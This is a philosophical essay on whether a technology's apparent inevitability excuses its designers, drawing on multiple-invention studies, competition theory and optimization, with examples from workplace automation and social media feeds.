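# Does the Inevitability of a Technology Excuse Its Designers?

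## The argument from inevitability and the conditions of moral responsibility

The argument from inevitability is the claim that the designers of a technology are not to blame for it, because it would have come about whatever they did. It draws on technological determinism, the family of views that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. People use the argument to defend the designers of automation (machines and software that take over human work) and social networks. In both cases, they argue that once processors became fast and cheap enough, somebody was going to build these technologies, so the people who did deserve no particular blame. A related defence, the efficiency claim, is that what works best determined the form of the technology, so nobody really chose it.

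Designers themselves sometimes argue this way. The founders of Mechanize, a startup that makes simulated workplaces and training data for AI systems, announced their aim as "the full automation of the economy" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *You Better Mechanize*). In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) say that a company like theirs faces a false choice between building software that replaces workers and building tools that merely help them. They argue that full replacements for human labour are coming because these will be so much more useful, so the founders can only hasten them or wait for somebody else to build them. They compare civilization to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water a little.

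The defence of the social feed is less explicit. Mosseri (2021), in *Shedding More Light on How Instagram Works*, recalls that when Instagram launched in 2010 it showed photos in the order people posted them. As the volume of posts grew, users missed more of them, and by 2016 they were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, including almost half of those from people close to them. The company therefore introduced a feed that puts first the posts it predicts each user will care about. This feed relies largely on engagement ranking, which orders posts by the clicks, comments, shares or viewing time the system expects them to get.

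Barnett and his co-founders were writing partly to recruit, and Mosseri, who runs Instagram, was trying to win back users' trust. Neither text was written to answer an accusation, but anyone who wanted to clear designers of blame could take most of the argument from them.

### The argument in steps

Put as an argument about blame, the appeal to inevitability runs:

1. New computing abilities made it nearly certain that the technology would appear.
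2. So the designer could not have prevented it.
3. Nobody is to blame for what they could not have prevented.
4. So the designer is not to blame for the technology.

Step 1 is a claim about history, but step 3 is a moral principle that historical evidence cannot settle. It closely resembles what philosophers call the control principle, which *Responsibility beyond control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) adopts in the form "People are blameworthy only for things within their control."

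Mark Zuckerberg has told a version of step 1 about social networks. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Commencement address at Harvard* (2017), he recalled telling a friend, on the night he launched Facebook, that one day someone would connect the whole world. He assumed that one of the big technology companies would do it, since they had the resources. But he told the graduates that when a change seems so clear that you are sure someone else will make it, "they won't. You will." He was offering encouragement and some credit, which make sense only if it matters who does the building.

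The efficiency claim needs its own argument, which is that competition or necessity pushes every builder towards the design that solves the problem best. On this argument, no builder really chose that design, so nobody is to blame for it. Barnett and colleagues supply the general premise when they write that "there is often only one efficient method of solving problems". In their example, a human cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots that do the whole job can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They conclude that machines that replace workers will beat tools that assist them in nearly every line of work.

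Either argument could succeed without the other. Perhaps somebody was bound to build a large social network, but its designers could still choose how to order the feed. There may be only one efficient way to make a poison gas, even though nobody had to make it.

### Three conditions of responsibility

Merel Noorman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. The person must be causally connected to the outcome, usually with some control over it. The person must have been able to know and weigh the possible consequences. The person must also have been free to choose, without outside forces completely determining the act.

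The causal condition can be hard to apply in computing even when nobody mentions inevitability. Noorman's example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and half-hearted investigation of earlier accidents all played a part. Researchers who reconstructed the events found it hard to blame a single person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, where it is hard to work out whose contribution mattered.

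A person who pleads inevitability also denies the causal condition, but for a different reason. They can admit that the designer produced the technology, and everyone may know exactly who wrote the code. In step 2, they deny that the designer controlled whether such a technology would exist. In the terms of this debate, the designer was not pivotal, because no choice of theirs would have changed the outcome.

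According to the efficiency claim, designers do not meet the condition of freedom: if physics and the market dictated the design, they had nothing to choose between. Matthew Talbert, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, quotes the philosopher Moritz Schlick's account of an unfree person as someone locked up, chained or held at gunpoint. Product teams are rarely in that position. When a manager says "we had no choice", the manager usually means that the other designs would have cost too much or lost too many customers. The efficiency claim therefore relies on a looser sense of having no choice, in which sufficiently bad alternatives do not count.

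Neither defence addresses whether designers knew what their technology would do. Ignorance is a separate plea, and its force can change over time. Noorman recounts the case of a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, and lost control when it spread much faster than he expected. Worms were new then, and it was at least arguable whether he had been negligent. Nobody would accept the same plea today. Zuckerberg makes a similar plea in his speech when he complains that people who work on complex problems get blamed for not fully understanding them, "even though it's impossible to know everything upfront". Whether or not that is a good excuse, it doesn't depend on whether a rival would have built Facebook. The founders of Mechanize could hardly plead ignorance of their product's main effect, since they predict the automation of virtually all human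 jobs.

### Excuses, justifications and other kinds of responsibility

J. L. Austin set out the classic distinction between justifications and excuses in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956). A person who offers a justification accepts responsibility for the act but denies that it was bad in the circumstances. A person who offers an excuse admits that the act was bad but denies some or all of the blame for it. Someone who drops a tea-tray because an emotional storm was about to break out in the room has a justification, while someone who drops it because of a wasp has an excuse. Philosophers still argue about the exact boundary, as Baron points out in *Excuses, Excuses*, but this rough distinction is enough for discussing designers.

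Excuses also come in degrees. Austin thought that the average excuse gets us "only out of the fire into the frying pan". Erin Kelly, in *What Is an Excuse?*, compares a thief who needs money to treat a sick child with a thief who wants video games. Most people would blame the desperate parent less for the same sort of theft. On her account, judging an act is separate from judging the person, and someone can act wrongly on purpose and still deserve less than full blame. Most of the excuses she discusses concern the wrongdoer's own situation or state of mind, such as strain, mistreatment, orders from a superior or illness. Inevitability is a somewhat odd excuse by comparison, because it concerns what other people would have done.

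The argument from inevitability, as numbered above, is an excuse. It would clear the designer even if the technology did a great deal of harm. Barnett and colleagues also offer a justification. They expect full automation to bring vast material abundance and medical cures that extend billions of lives, and think people should speed it up for that reason. If they are right about the benefits, the designers may have done nothing that needs excusing. Mosseri's defence is also mostly a justification, since he argues that the ranked feed shows people more of what they want to see.

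Some pleas are hard to classify as either excuses or justifications. Austin wrote that a person who had no choice has "an excuse (or justification)" and may still accept responsibility. The replacement argument, "If I don't do it, someone else will", can also serve as either. People use it before the act as a reason to go ahead and afterwards to ask for leniency.

Blame is only one kind of responsibility. Van de Poel and Sand distinguish it from three others, and each requires a different amount of control. One is what they call accountability, the duty to explain oneself. If you suddenly slap someone in the middle of a conversation, that person may fairly ask why. If a seizure caused the slap, you are not to blame, but the question was still fair because it required only a reasonable suspicion that you were in control. A designer who replies to critics that the technology was inevitable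 is already offering this kind of explanation.

If the slap caused serious injury, you should also help and call a doctor, even if you slapped the person during a seizure. Some philosophers hold that you are morally liable to repair such harm only if you are to blame for it, while others think that having caused it can be enough. Legal liability depends instead on the rules of a legal system. Erin Kelly notes that criminal law recognises only a narrow set of excuses, so a court can rightly find someone guilty whom it would be unfair to blame morally.

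Responsibility also includes duties about the future. Van de Poel and Sand describe forward-looking responsibility as an obligation to see to it that something comes about, and give the example of the director of a public transport company, who must hire qualified drivers, buy safe vehicles and have mechanics inspect them regularly. The director has these duties even though a storm may cause an accident that no director could have prevented. The conclusion of the numbered argument concerns blame for a technology that already exists, so a defender would need further premises to show that its designers need not fix it next year.

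### Inevitable technologies and determinism about the will

The word "inevitable" also turns up in the much older debate about free will, where it means something else. Causal determinism, as Talbert explains it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature make every event inevitable, human decisions included. Peter van Inwagen argued that if this is true our acts are not up to us, since neither the remote past nor the laws of nature are up to us. Compatibilists, who think that freedom and determinism can both be real, reply that a person who acts as they choose, without chains or threats, may be free in the sense that matters. (Some of them add that responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise at all.)

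Someone who pleads the inevitability of a technology need not take a position on determinism. They claim only that a rival would have shipped something similar if the designer had refused, and they can accept that the designer was able to refuse. Determinism is the far stronger claim that, given the past, nobody could have acted otherwise, including a designer who did not refuse.

Determinism and technological inevitability differ most clearly in what they imply would have happened if people had chosen differently. Barnett and colleagues believe that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now". A determinist has no special reason to believe that. If determinism is true, choices are among the causes of what happens, and a different choice, had the past produced one, might have led to a very different outcome. So even in a fully deterministic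 world, it could be that no technology is inevitable, because each invention depends on one person's decision. A technology could also be inevitable in a world of perfectly free people, as long as enough of them wanted to build it.

If determinism excuses software engineers from blame, it also excuses burglars. Defenders of designers want a narrower excuse that covers engineers but not burglars.

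### Existence, timing, form and terms of use

In the numbered argument, "the technology" can mean several things, and the argument is valid only if the phrase has the same meaning in steps 1 and 4. A defender might mean that the technology was bound to exist, to arrive when it did, to take a certain form, or to be used on certain terms.

Existence is the most general of these. For example, Kevin Kelly, who co-founded the technology magazine *Wired*, said in Smithsonian Magazine's *Wired Founder Kevin Kelly On the Technologies That Will Dominate Our Future* that telephones were inevitable but the iPhone was not. Like the founders of Mechanize, he compares technology to water in a valley, but he draws a different lesson. A raindrop will certainly run downhill, but nobody can predict its path, and Kelly thinks people have a lot of choice over the specifics of a technology.

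OpenAI trained the language model GPT-4 in 2022. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power for a model of that level first became available around 2020. They treat this short gap of two years as a sign that inventions follow quickly once the conditions are in place. But how long such gaps last may depend on what particular people do. The founders seem to agree, because they close their essay by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable".

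Instagram's feed shows how the form of a technology can vary. The network has existed with both a chronological feed and a ranked one, and ranking involves many settings. Mosseri lists the five actions the company considers most closely when ordering the main feed: spending a few seconds on a post, commenting on it, liking it, resharing it and tapping on the profile photo. A post's position depends on how likely each action is and how heavily the company weighs it. The company has changed some of these decisions. For example, it used to show Stories (short-lived posts) less prominently if they reshared something from the feed, but stopped after users found that such posts reached fewer people than they expected during big public events.

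Terms of use are the conditions on which people get to use a technology once it exists. Kelly considers the arrival of the internet inevitable, for example, but thinks people can still decide whether it will be "open or closed, neutral or not". A neutral network is one whose operators treat all traffic alike. Even Barnett and colleagues, who go much further than Kelly on the inevitability of a technology's existence and form, allow that governments may be able to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use, though they think nobody can forgo it entirely.

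## How a technology comes to be nearly certain, and what stays open

According to step 1 of the numbered argument, new computing abilities made the technology nearly certain to appear. Technological determinists have offered reasons to expect this of technology in general. They make claims about both how technology develops and how it affects society. Smith (1994) notes in *Does Technology Drive History?*, a collection of essays on the subject, that Karl Marx started the modern debate with a remark about technology's effect on society, in which he linked the hand-mill to feudal lords and the steam-mill to industrial capitalists.

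Technological determinism combines two claims, that technology develops by its own logic and that it shapes society, and people can accept one without the other. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, takes a more determinist view than most of how technology shapes society. It argues, for example, that whole societies are shaped by whether they farm rice, which needs irrigation that a large group has to fund and control, or wheat, which suits family farms. But it also argues that people can influence how a new technology arrives. A defence of designers needs only the first claim. The second doesn't help them, because the more a technology shapes society, the more their decisions about it matter.

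To explain why technology would follow its own logic, determinists usually point to prerequisites, the number of people working on the same problem, and competition.

### Prerequisites and independent inventors

Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or electric lighting before learning to generate electricity. Barnett and colleagues use these examples to argue that technologies form a tree in which each step depends on earlier ones, and that people discover this tree rather than design it.

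Prerequisites set the earliest date at which something can be invented, but somebody still has to invent it. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology and is quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, points out that the scientific and technical ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. Potter suspects that waits like this are common. Prerequisites can also leave the order of inventions open. *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago's long reply to Barnett and colleagues, gives the example of weapons and defences: "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields."

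The sociologist Robert Merton added a second condition in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. If many people are trying, one of them giving up hardly affects whether the discovery is made.

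The evidence for this is that inventors have repeatedly come up with the same thing independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the modern method of smelting aluminium in 1886 without knowing of each other's work. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office. Bell's was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's was the thirty-ninth.

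In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to the summary in AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place and do not depend on any single inventor. They also thought that nobody could know in advance which inventions were coming. That would weaken the defence of a designer who says they went ahead because they could see somebody else was about to.

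Merton collected 264 cases of his own. He argued that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining, and that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", as *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes him. One of his cases was the scientist Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished that other people later made independently. Merton also pointed to how anxious scientists are to publish first. The historian John Hedley Brooke explains Merton's reasoning that when a discovery has only one discoverer, somebody else would usually have made it if that person had not.

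This may well be true of many discoveries, but it makes the theory very hard to test. If two people make a discovery, that supports Merton, and if only one person does, he can say that publication stopped the others from trying.

### How often people invent the same thing

In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy points out a more basic problem with the lists. They show that several people can have the same idea, but Ogburn and Thomas did not count the inventions that had only one inventor, so nobody can work out from their list how common multiple invention is.

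Clancy gathers several estimates of how often people independently reach the same result. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966, and 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once. Only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If the average project was about half finished, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%. Later researchers found a similar figure in structural biology, where scientists put almost every protein structure they solve into a shared databank before publishing it. For 2.9% of proteins, more than one team had been working independently on the same or a closely related structure. The figure for patents is much lower. Until 2013 the US patent office gave a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to file, so it had to rule on competing claims. It made 1,329 such rulings between 1998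 and 2014, equivalent to about 0.02% of the patents granted over a comparable period.

Clancy then asks what would happen if a discoverer dropped the idea. If others have a chance *p* of finding it each year, the chance that nobody finds it in twenty years is (1 − *p*)^20. At 2% to 3% a year, that is 54% to 67%, so a typical paper might have no replacement for a generation. But important problems attract far more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10% chance of discovery each year, the chance that everyone misses it for twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main course of science and technology is fairly robust, but the smaller developments that branch off it are not.

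Clancy says these calculations are rough. They assume that the chance stays the same every year, and the 10% is a supposition. Researchers can rarely observe how long a rediscovery would take, because people stop looking once somebody publishes. War gives a partial test. After the First World War broke out, scientists cited work from the other side far less, and the topics of their papers drifted further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years and asked everyone in the United States who might be able to help. Soviet mathematicians had already done a great deal of work on such problems.

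Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* covers only major inventions. Its sample is about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970, taken from a Wikipedia list of those with a profound and lasting effect on the world. Potter found more than one effort at 105 of them (55%) and more than one success or near-success at 72 (38%). Both rates are far above those for ordinary papers and patents. Automation and social networks are major inventions, so Potter's figures are the better guide to them.

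Potter's figures are somewhat uncertain because he had to judge whether the efforts were independent. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanizing rubber, for example, but Hancock apparently started only after he got a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how it was made. If Goodyear had given up, Hancock might never have begun. Potter tried to leave out such copying but doubts that he always succeeded. He also counted some ideas that nobody had made to work. One was a transistor described in a 1926 patent, 22 years before Bell Labs filed its own. The inventor almost certainly could not have built it with the materials of the time.

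The largest recent study, *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), makes a bolder claim, that breakthroughs are inevitable, on weaker evidence. It examined 12,564 highly cited papers that scored well on the disruption index, which measures how often later authors cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. It treated papers that had displaced the same earlier work as versions of one breakthrough. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026), a critique of another study that used the index, argues that citation patterns can't identify breakthroughs in this way. The study's examples also raise doubts about whether the matching discoveries were independent. It counts Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's paper on DNA as a parallel to James Watson and Francis Crick's, but Watson and Crick had used Franklin's data.

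One of their findings is useful whatever one thinks of the index, because they also found it in Merton's cases and two other collections. If discoverers turned up independently and at the same rate for every problem, the number per discovery would follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for chance events. Instead, a few discoveries had a great many discoverers. When discoverers crowd onto some problems, more discoveries go unmade than the average suggests. Suppose possible discoveries average two successful discoverers each. Under a Poisson distribution, about 14% of them (e^−2) would have none. If the same people were spread by chance over only half of the problems, about 51% would have none.

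The counts are decent evidence that an important technology will exist, and weaker evidence about when. They are little evidence about its form, because anyone who counts multiples has to decide what to treat as the same invention. Potter's examples include two different types of steam turbine, Carl Gustaf de Laval's of 1882 and Charles Parsons's of 1884. They also include two photographic methods, which are good evidence that photography was coming but leave open whether photographs could be copied. Louis Daguerre made one-off pictures on metal plates, while Henry Talbot made paper negatives from which he could print copies.

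We can learn even less from the counts about terms of use. Western Union owned the rights to Gray's telephone and fought Bell's company in court until 1879. If Western Union had won, Americans would still have had telephones, but a different company would have controlled them.

### Competition

A society can know about an invention and still not use it, so determinists also appeal to competition. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has given the most careful account of how it works. Countries and companies try out different technologies and ways of organising themselves. Those that adopt the more powerful ones get richer or win wars. The others copy them, or lose ground until they no longer matter. This can happen even if nobody likes the technology. According to Dafoe's theory, which he calls military–economic adaptationism, economic and military competition can confine the development of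 technology to a fairly fixed path.

Dafoe thinks this is compatible with the work of historians and sociologists who find choices and power struggles behind every machine. He argues that both sides can be right, depending above all on the scale at which they look. Armies with guns beat armies without them over several centuries and a whole continent, but within a single ministry over five years, officials argue about which gun to buy, and a different official might have bought another one. Scale matters for blame because people usually blame particular designers for what they did over a few years, which is the scale at which competition explains least.

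Competition also depends on what people expect. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the belief that AI will transform society creates pressure to be first. They trace part of this reasoning to the computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that the gains from superintelligent machines would be so large that people would do anything to build them first. If builders expected less from a technology, some would stop competing to build it, even if the technology had not changed.

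Barnett and colleagues combine arguments about prerequisites, independent inventors and competition. Their essay opens with the claim that the course of civilization is already fixed. Their later claim is narrower and harder to dismiss. They argue that nobody can prevent a technology if its adopters stand to gain "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

The narrower claim lets Barnett and colleagues answer the two most obvious counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. Regulation has held back nuclear power in the United States, but people there could burn coal, oil and gas instead at nearly the same cost. They think nuclear weapons are a better test because nothing else is nearly as powerful, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Human cloning is harder to answer, and they grant that it looks like a genuine counterexample.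 They reply that cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation.

They also cite governments that tried to hold a technology back and failed. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which had a back door for the authorities. That effort collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

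These cases are fairly good evidence that the technologies were nearly certain to exist, but much weaker evidence that their form and terms of use were. Strong encryption was going to exist with or without the Clipper Chip, and the fight was over whether it would have a back door. Nuclear weapons exist, but most countries have none, and no country has used one in war since 1945.

Each technology also has to meet the test of quick and overwhelming advantage separately. AI that could do most jobs might well meet it. It is more doubtful that a social network does, since a country without one doesn't obviously fall behind in wealth or weapons. Competition between companies may still have made social networks hard to avoid, but that pressure is different from the one that spread nuclear weapons.

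### The arithmetic of many builders

Simple probability shows how many inventors can add up to near-certainty. Suppose a designer refuses to build something, and ten other teams each have a 30% chance of building it within ten years. (These numbers are made up for illustration.) Each team fails with probability 0.7. If their fortunes are independent, all ten fail with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

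1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%.

No single team is even likely to succeed, yet the technology is almost sure to arrive.

Now add a 20% chance of some common obstacle that would stop all ten teams, such as a ban, a shortage of chips or a scientific dead end. The technology appears only if there is no such obstacle and at least one team succeeds:

0.8 × (1 − 0.7^10) ≈ 78%.

More teams barely help. With a hundred of them, the chance is still only 80%, because the obstacle stops them all.

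The obstacle also lowers each team's own chance from 30% to 24%, but this explains only a small part of the drop. If each team had a 37.5% chance when there was no obstacle, its overall chance would be 30% again, yet the chance that at least one team succeeds would rise only to 79%. The drop comes mainly from the teams' tendency to fail together. If all ten always succeeded or failed together, the chance of any success would be just 30%.

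Anyone who says that a technology was nearly certain because many people were working on it needs to show that those people did not all depend on the same thing. Often they do. They may buy chips from one supplier, build on the same published paper or raise money from the same few investors. They may all be working on the technology because they believe the prediction that Fisher and Severini describe. Hancock's work on rubber depended on Goodyear's, so it would be a mistake to count them as two independent chances.

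Dependence between teams can also raise the chance that at least one succeeds, because when one team fails, its engineers and investors may move to a rival. A calculation that treats the teams as independent would then underestimate that chance.

If each team's 30% chance of success is spread evenly over the ten years, the ten teams together have about a 30% chance of success in any one year, and the expected wait is about 34 months. With the reluctant designer's team as an eleventh, the expected wait would be about 31 months. On these assumptions, the designer's decision to join would hardly have affected whether the technology arrived, but it would have brought it forward by about three months.

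### Technologies that people delayed, refused or did without

Drago calls the view of Barnett and colleagues "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Like Barnett and colleagues, Drago has a commercial stake in the argument, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, a company building AI meant to help people stay in work.

Drago's best historical case is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the inventions that separate civilizations arrived at independently. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He also mentions an ancient Greek device for tracking the heavens, which nothing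 matched in complexity until at least the fourteenth century, and Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for almost two thousand years.

A determinist can reply that all these things arrived eventually, and that Mexico City, for example, is now full of cars. Drago expects this reply and says that no evidence could refute it. The reply is also of little use to a designer. If a harmful technology would otherwise have arrived two centuries later, the designer who built it now has exposed several generations to it. Inevitability can excuse a designer only if it means that somebody else would have built the technology soon.

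Drago also objects that Barnett and colleagues judge a technology's importance by what happened to it, so that its advantages count as decisive only if it spread. This is only partly fair, because they set cloning aside on the grounds that its benefits would come slowly, which people could have said before anyone tried to ban it. But a test of "overwhelming" advantage needs a threshold that people can apply in advance, and the essay doesn't give one.

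Drago's reply on energy is stronger. Barnett and colleagues say that people can restrain a technology when it has good substitutes. Drago points out that fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time. Governments and investors put money into renewable energy while it was still uncompetitive, and it became cheap enough to compete. Whether a technology has a substitute can therefore depend on what people decided to fund years earlier. People were going to want electricity in any case, so this is evidence that they can choose a technology's form and timing.

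Matthijs Maas has collected cases of societies whose technology took unusual paths, and in *No True Scotland* he defends using such old examples. Cahokia became a large and hierarchical society in North America without any writing system. A determinist might object that places like this were never real technological civilizations, but Maas answers that this argument easily becomes circular. If a society must have writing, stone monuments and a standing army to count as a civilization, then all civilizations have them by definition. The surviving record is also biased. In the second century the Kushan people built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall in what is now Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them to the ground.

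Maas takes more seriously an objection from the economist Robert Heilbroner, who thought that technical change looks more haphazard before capitalism because no strong economic force was guiding it. Maas replies that premodern societies were far from static, and that historians still disagree about which earlier technologies the industrial revolution needed. Both points are reasonable, but they don't answer Heilbroner's objection. If competition narrows the choice of technologies, as Dafoe argues, we should expect societies under weaker competition to differ more. Maas and Drago's cases are good evidence that prerequisites alone do not make a technology inevitable, but much weaker evidence about two software companies competing for the same customers.

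### Technological momentum

A technology also becomes harder to change as it ages, as the historian Thomas Hughes argued in his essay on "technological momentum" in the collection that Smith edited. People can shape a young system fairly easily. As it grows, it acquires trained staff, special machinery, buildings and customers who rely on it. By then it is expensive to change and has more influence on society than society has on it.

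One of Hughes's examples is the dam at Muscle Shoals in Alabama. The US government planned it during the First World War to supply power for making nitrogen compounds, which it needed for explosives. The war ended before the dam was finished, and the government needed a new use for the enormous dam and its power station. The dam later became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public agency that supplied electricity to the region.

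If Hughes is right, determinists are mostly describing old systems, while their critics are mostly describing young ones. His idea weakens designers' plea of inevitability, because they usually do their work while the system is young. Someone who joins a large company fifteen years later has a better claim that it was too late to change course. The original designers can instead plead that nobody could yet tell how the system would turn out, but their ignorance doesn't show that they had no choice.

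### From existence to form

Evidence that a technology was bound to exist may say very little about the form it took. Go back to the ten independent teams, and suppose that there are four workable designs and that each team is equally likely to choose any of them. The chance that somebody builds the technology is still 97%. But each team now has only a 7.5% chance of building it in one particular design, so the chance that anybody does is

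1 − 0.925^10 ≈ 54%.

The chance that the first team to succeed uses that design is even lower, about 24%. If the first product on the market sets the pattern for the rest, a technology that was almost certain to exist can easily take a form that was unlikely.

The evidence for convergence between societies has a similar gap. Barnett and colleagues note that several civilizations invented writing. They grant that the details varied, with clay tablets in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt and bamboo strips in China, and attribute this to local materials. But the more broadly we describe a technology, the more often we will find that separate societies invented it, and a broad description leaves out most of what people complain about. Critics of Instagram, for example, rarely object to people being able to share photos online.

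*Water Above the Ocean* illustrates this with the British Empire, which it argues Britain was bound to lose because it cost too much to run. But Canada and Australia gained independence slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. An official who handled India's independence badly could not defend himself by saying that it was going to happen anyway.

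Barnett and colleagues would reply that technology is different, because there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. If only one of the four designs were workable, every team that succeeded would have to use it, and the chance of getting that design would be 97% too. To tell whether that is the case, somebody has to study how well the other designs would have worked, because counting inventors can't show this.

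## What the claim that a design is simply the efficient one leaves out

Comparing designs requires a standard for what counts as working well, and the word "optimal" does not supply one. A design is optimal only for a particular goal, among the options somebody considered, over a certain period, and counting the burdens on certain people. Once somebody has settled all four, there may well be a single best design, and calculation alone may be enough to find it. The efficiency claim describes only that calculation and leaves out the people who made the four choices.

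### Four inputs to an optimum

Mathematical optimization finds, among a set of possible decisions, the one that scores best on a stated measure, called the objective function. If *X* is the set of designs under consideration and *f* is the objective function, the optimal design is the *x* in *X* with the highest *f*(*x*), or the lowest if the goal is to minimize *f*. Somebody has to choose both *X* and *f* before the calculation can start. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) examines these choices and the harm that people can cause by neglecting them.

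Senior managers usually choose the goal, and engineers turn it into something a computer can measure. Either step can go wrong. Laufer and colleagues cite, among other cases, an algorithm that helps distribute health services to about 200 million Americans a year. Its developers trained it to predict each patient's future costs as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so the scores directed help to fewer of them. This could have happened even if the algorithm had predicted costs perfectly.

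Managers and engineers also decide which options to consider, within limits set by physics, budgets and the law. Whether they treat something as a goal or a limit matters a great deal. Laufer and colleagues imagine a city that wants affordable transport for everyone. It could let private companies maximise profit as long as they provide a minimum level of service to poor neighbourhoods, or it could have a public agency maximise access within a budget. Both plans take account of access and money, but they can lead to very different bus networks, because a company that only has to meet a minimum has no reason to exceed it.

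Someone chooses the time span by deciding how long to run a test and when to count the results. Investors who want good figures every quarter push for a short span. Laufer and colleagues give the example of software that sends police to the places where past records show the most crime. On any one day, this may be the best use of the patrols. But police record more crime where they patrol, so the software sends them back to the same streets the next day. A decision that looked optimal once can do harm when repeated for years.

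Managers are also the first to decide whose costs count, although courts, regulators and trade unions can force them to include others. A shirt company looking for the cheapest cloth may buy from a factory with dangerous working conditions, because injuries to another firm's workers do not appear in its accounts. If the managers know about the conditions and still leave them out, the omission is deliberate, but an outsider can't tell this from the cost formula.

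Because people can adjust all of these inputs, Laufer and colleagues point out that any decision can be the solution to some optimization problem if someone narrows the options enough and picks a suitable objective. The essay by Barnett and colleagues shows how easy it is to overlook the objective. Their thousand cleaning robots are the efficient choice if the aim is to clean as many rooms as possible per hour of human work, but if the aim is the lowest cost per room, the efficient choice depends on the price of robots and the wages of cleaners.

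### Three feeds and one penalty

An invented example shows how much can depend on a single number. Suppose a social network has tested three ways of ordering its feed, and has measured how long the average user spends on each and how many users later regret the time. (Researchers have compared real feeds on similar measures, but these figures are made up.) The company scores each feed as

score = minutes per day − penalty × percentage of users who regret the time.

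| Feed | Minutes per day | Users who regret it | Score with penalty 0 | Score with penalty 0.5 | Score with penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40% | **60** | 40 | 20 |
| B | 54 | 22% | 54 | **43** | 32 |
| C | 45 | 12% | 45 | 39 | **33** |

Feed A is best if the penalty for regret is 0, B if it is 0.5, and C if it is 1. No feed is worse than another on both time and regret, since each one that holds users for longer also leaves more of them with regrets. The best feed therefore depends on the penalty. Engineers can measure minutes and regret, but setting the penalty means deciding how many minutes of use are worth one more person's regret, which is a moral question that testing can't answer.

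Feed A ranks first when the penalty is below 1/3, B when it is between 1/3 and 0.9, and C when it is above 0.9. We can therefore infer the range of the company's penalty from the feed it launches. If it knows these figures and launches A, it is accepting one more regretful user in every hundred for each extra 20 seconds of average daily use, even if its managers never discussed that trade.

The company might answer that users should set the penalty themselves by choosing among the three feeds. That is reasonable, but the company would still decide whether to offer the choice and which feed people get if they never open the settings.

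Even a company that cares only about minutes has to choose the period over which to count them. Suppose that 5% of the users who regret their time leave each month, and that the other figures stay the same. Feed A then loses 2% of its users a month, B loses 1.1% and C loses 0.6%. At first A brings in the most use. After a year B has overtaken A because more of B's users remain, and after just over three years C has overtaken B. A manager who judges the feeds after a four-week test will pick A and can truthfully say that the data supported the choice.

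The best compromise also depends on which designs are compared. Feed B was the best compromise among those the company had thought of testing, but a new feed D that held people for 56 minutes and left 20% with regrets would beat it on both counts.

### Engineers' claims to neutrality

Designers sometimes say that these choices are not theirs. Green (2018), in *Data Science as Political Action*, replies to data scientists who tell their critics "I'm just an engineer" or say that it isn't their job to take political positions. One of his examples comes from the historian Peter Norton. When cars began to fill American streets in the 1920s, causing chaos, many cities turned to traffic engineers as disinterested experts. The engineers retimed the signals so that cars could flow freely, assuming that efficient traffic was good for everybody. This helped turn streets into roads for motorists, where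 pedestrians no longer belonged.

Any timing of traffic signals makes somebody wait, so whoever sets the signals has to decide how much a pedestrian's delay matters compared with a driver's. Engineers may calculate the timings correctly, but the result still depends on how the two delays are weighted, even if the engineers never considered the question.

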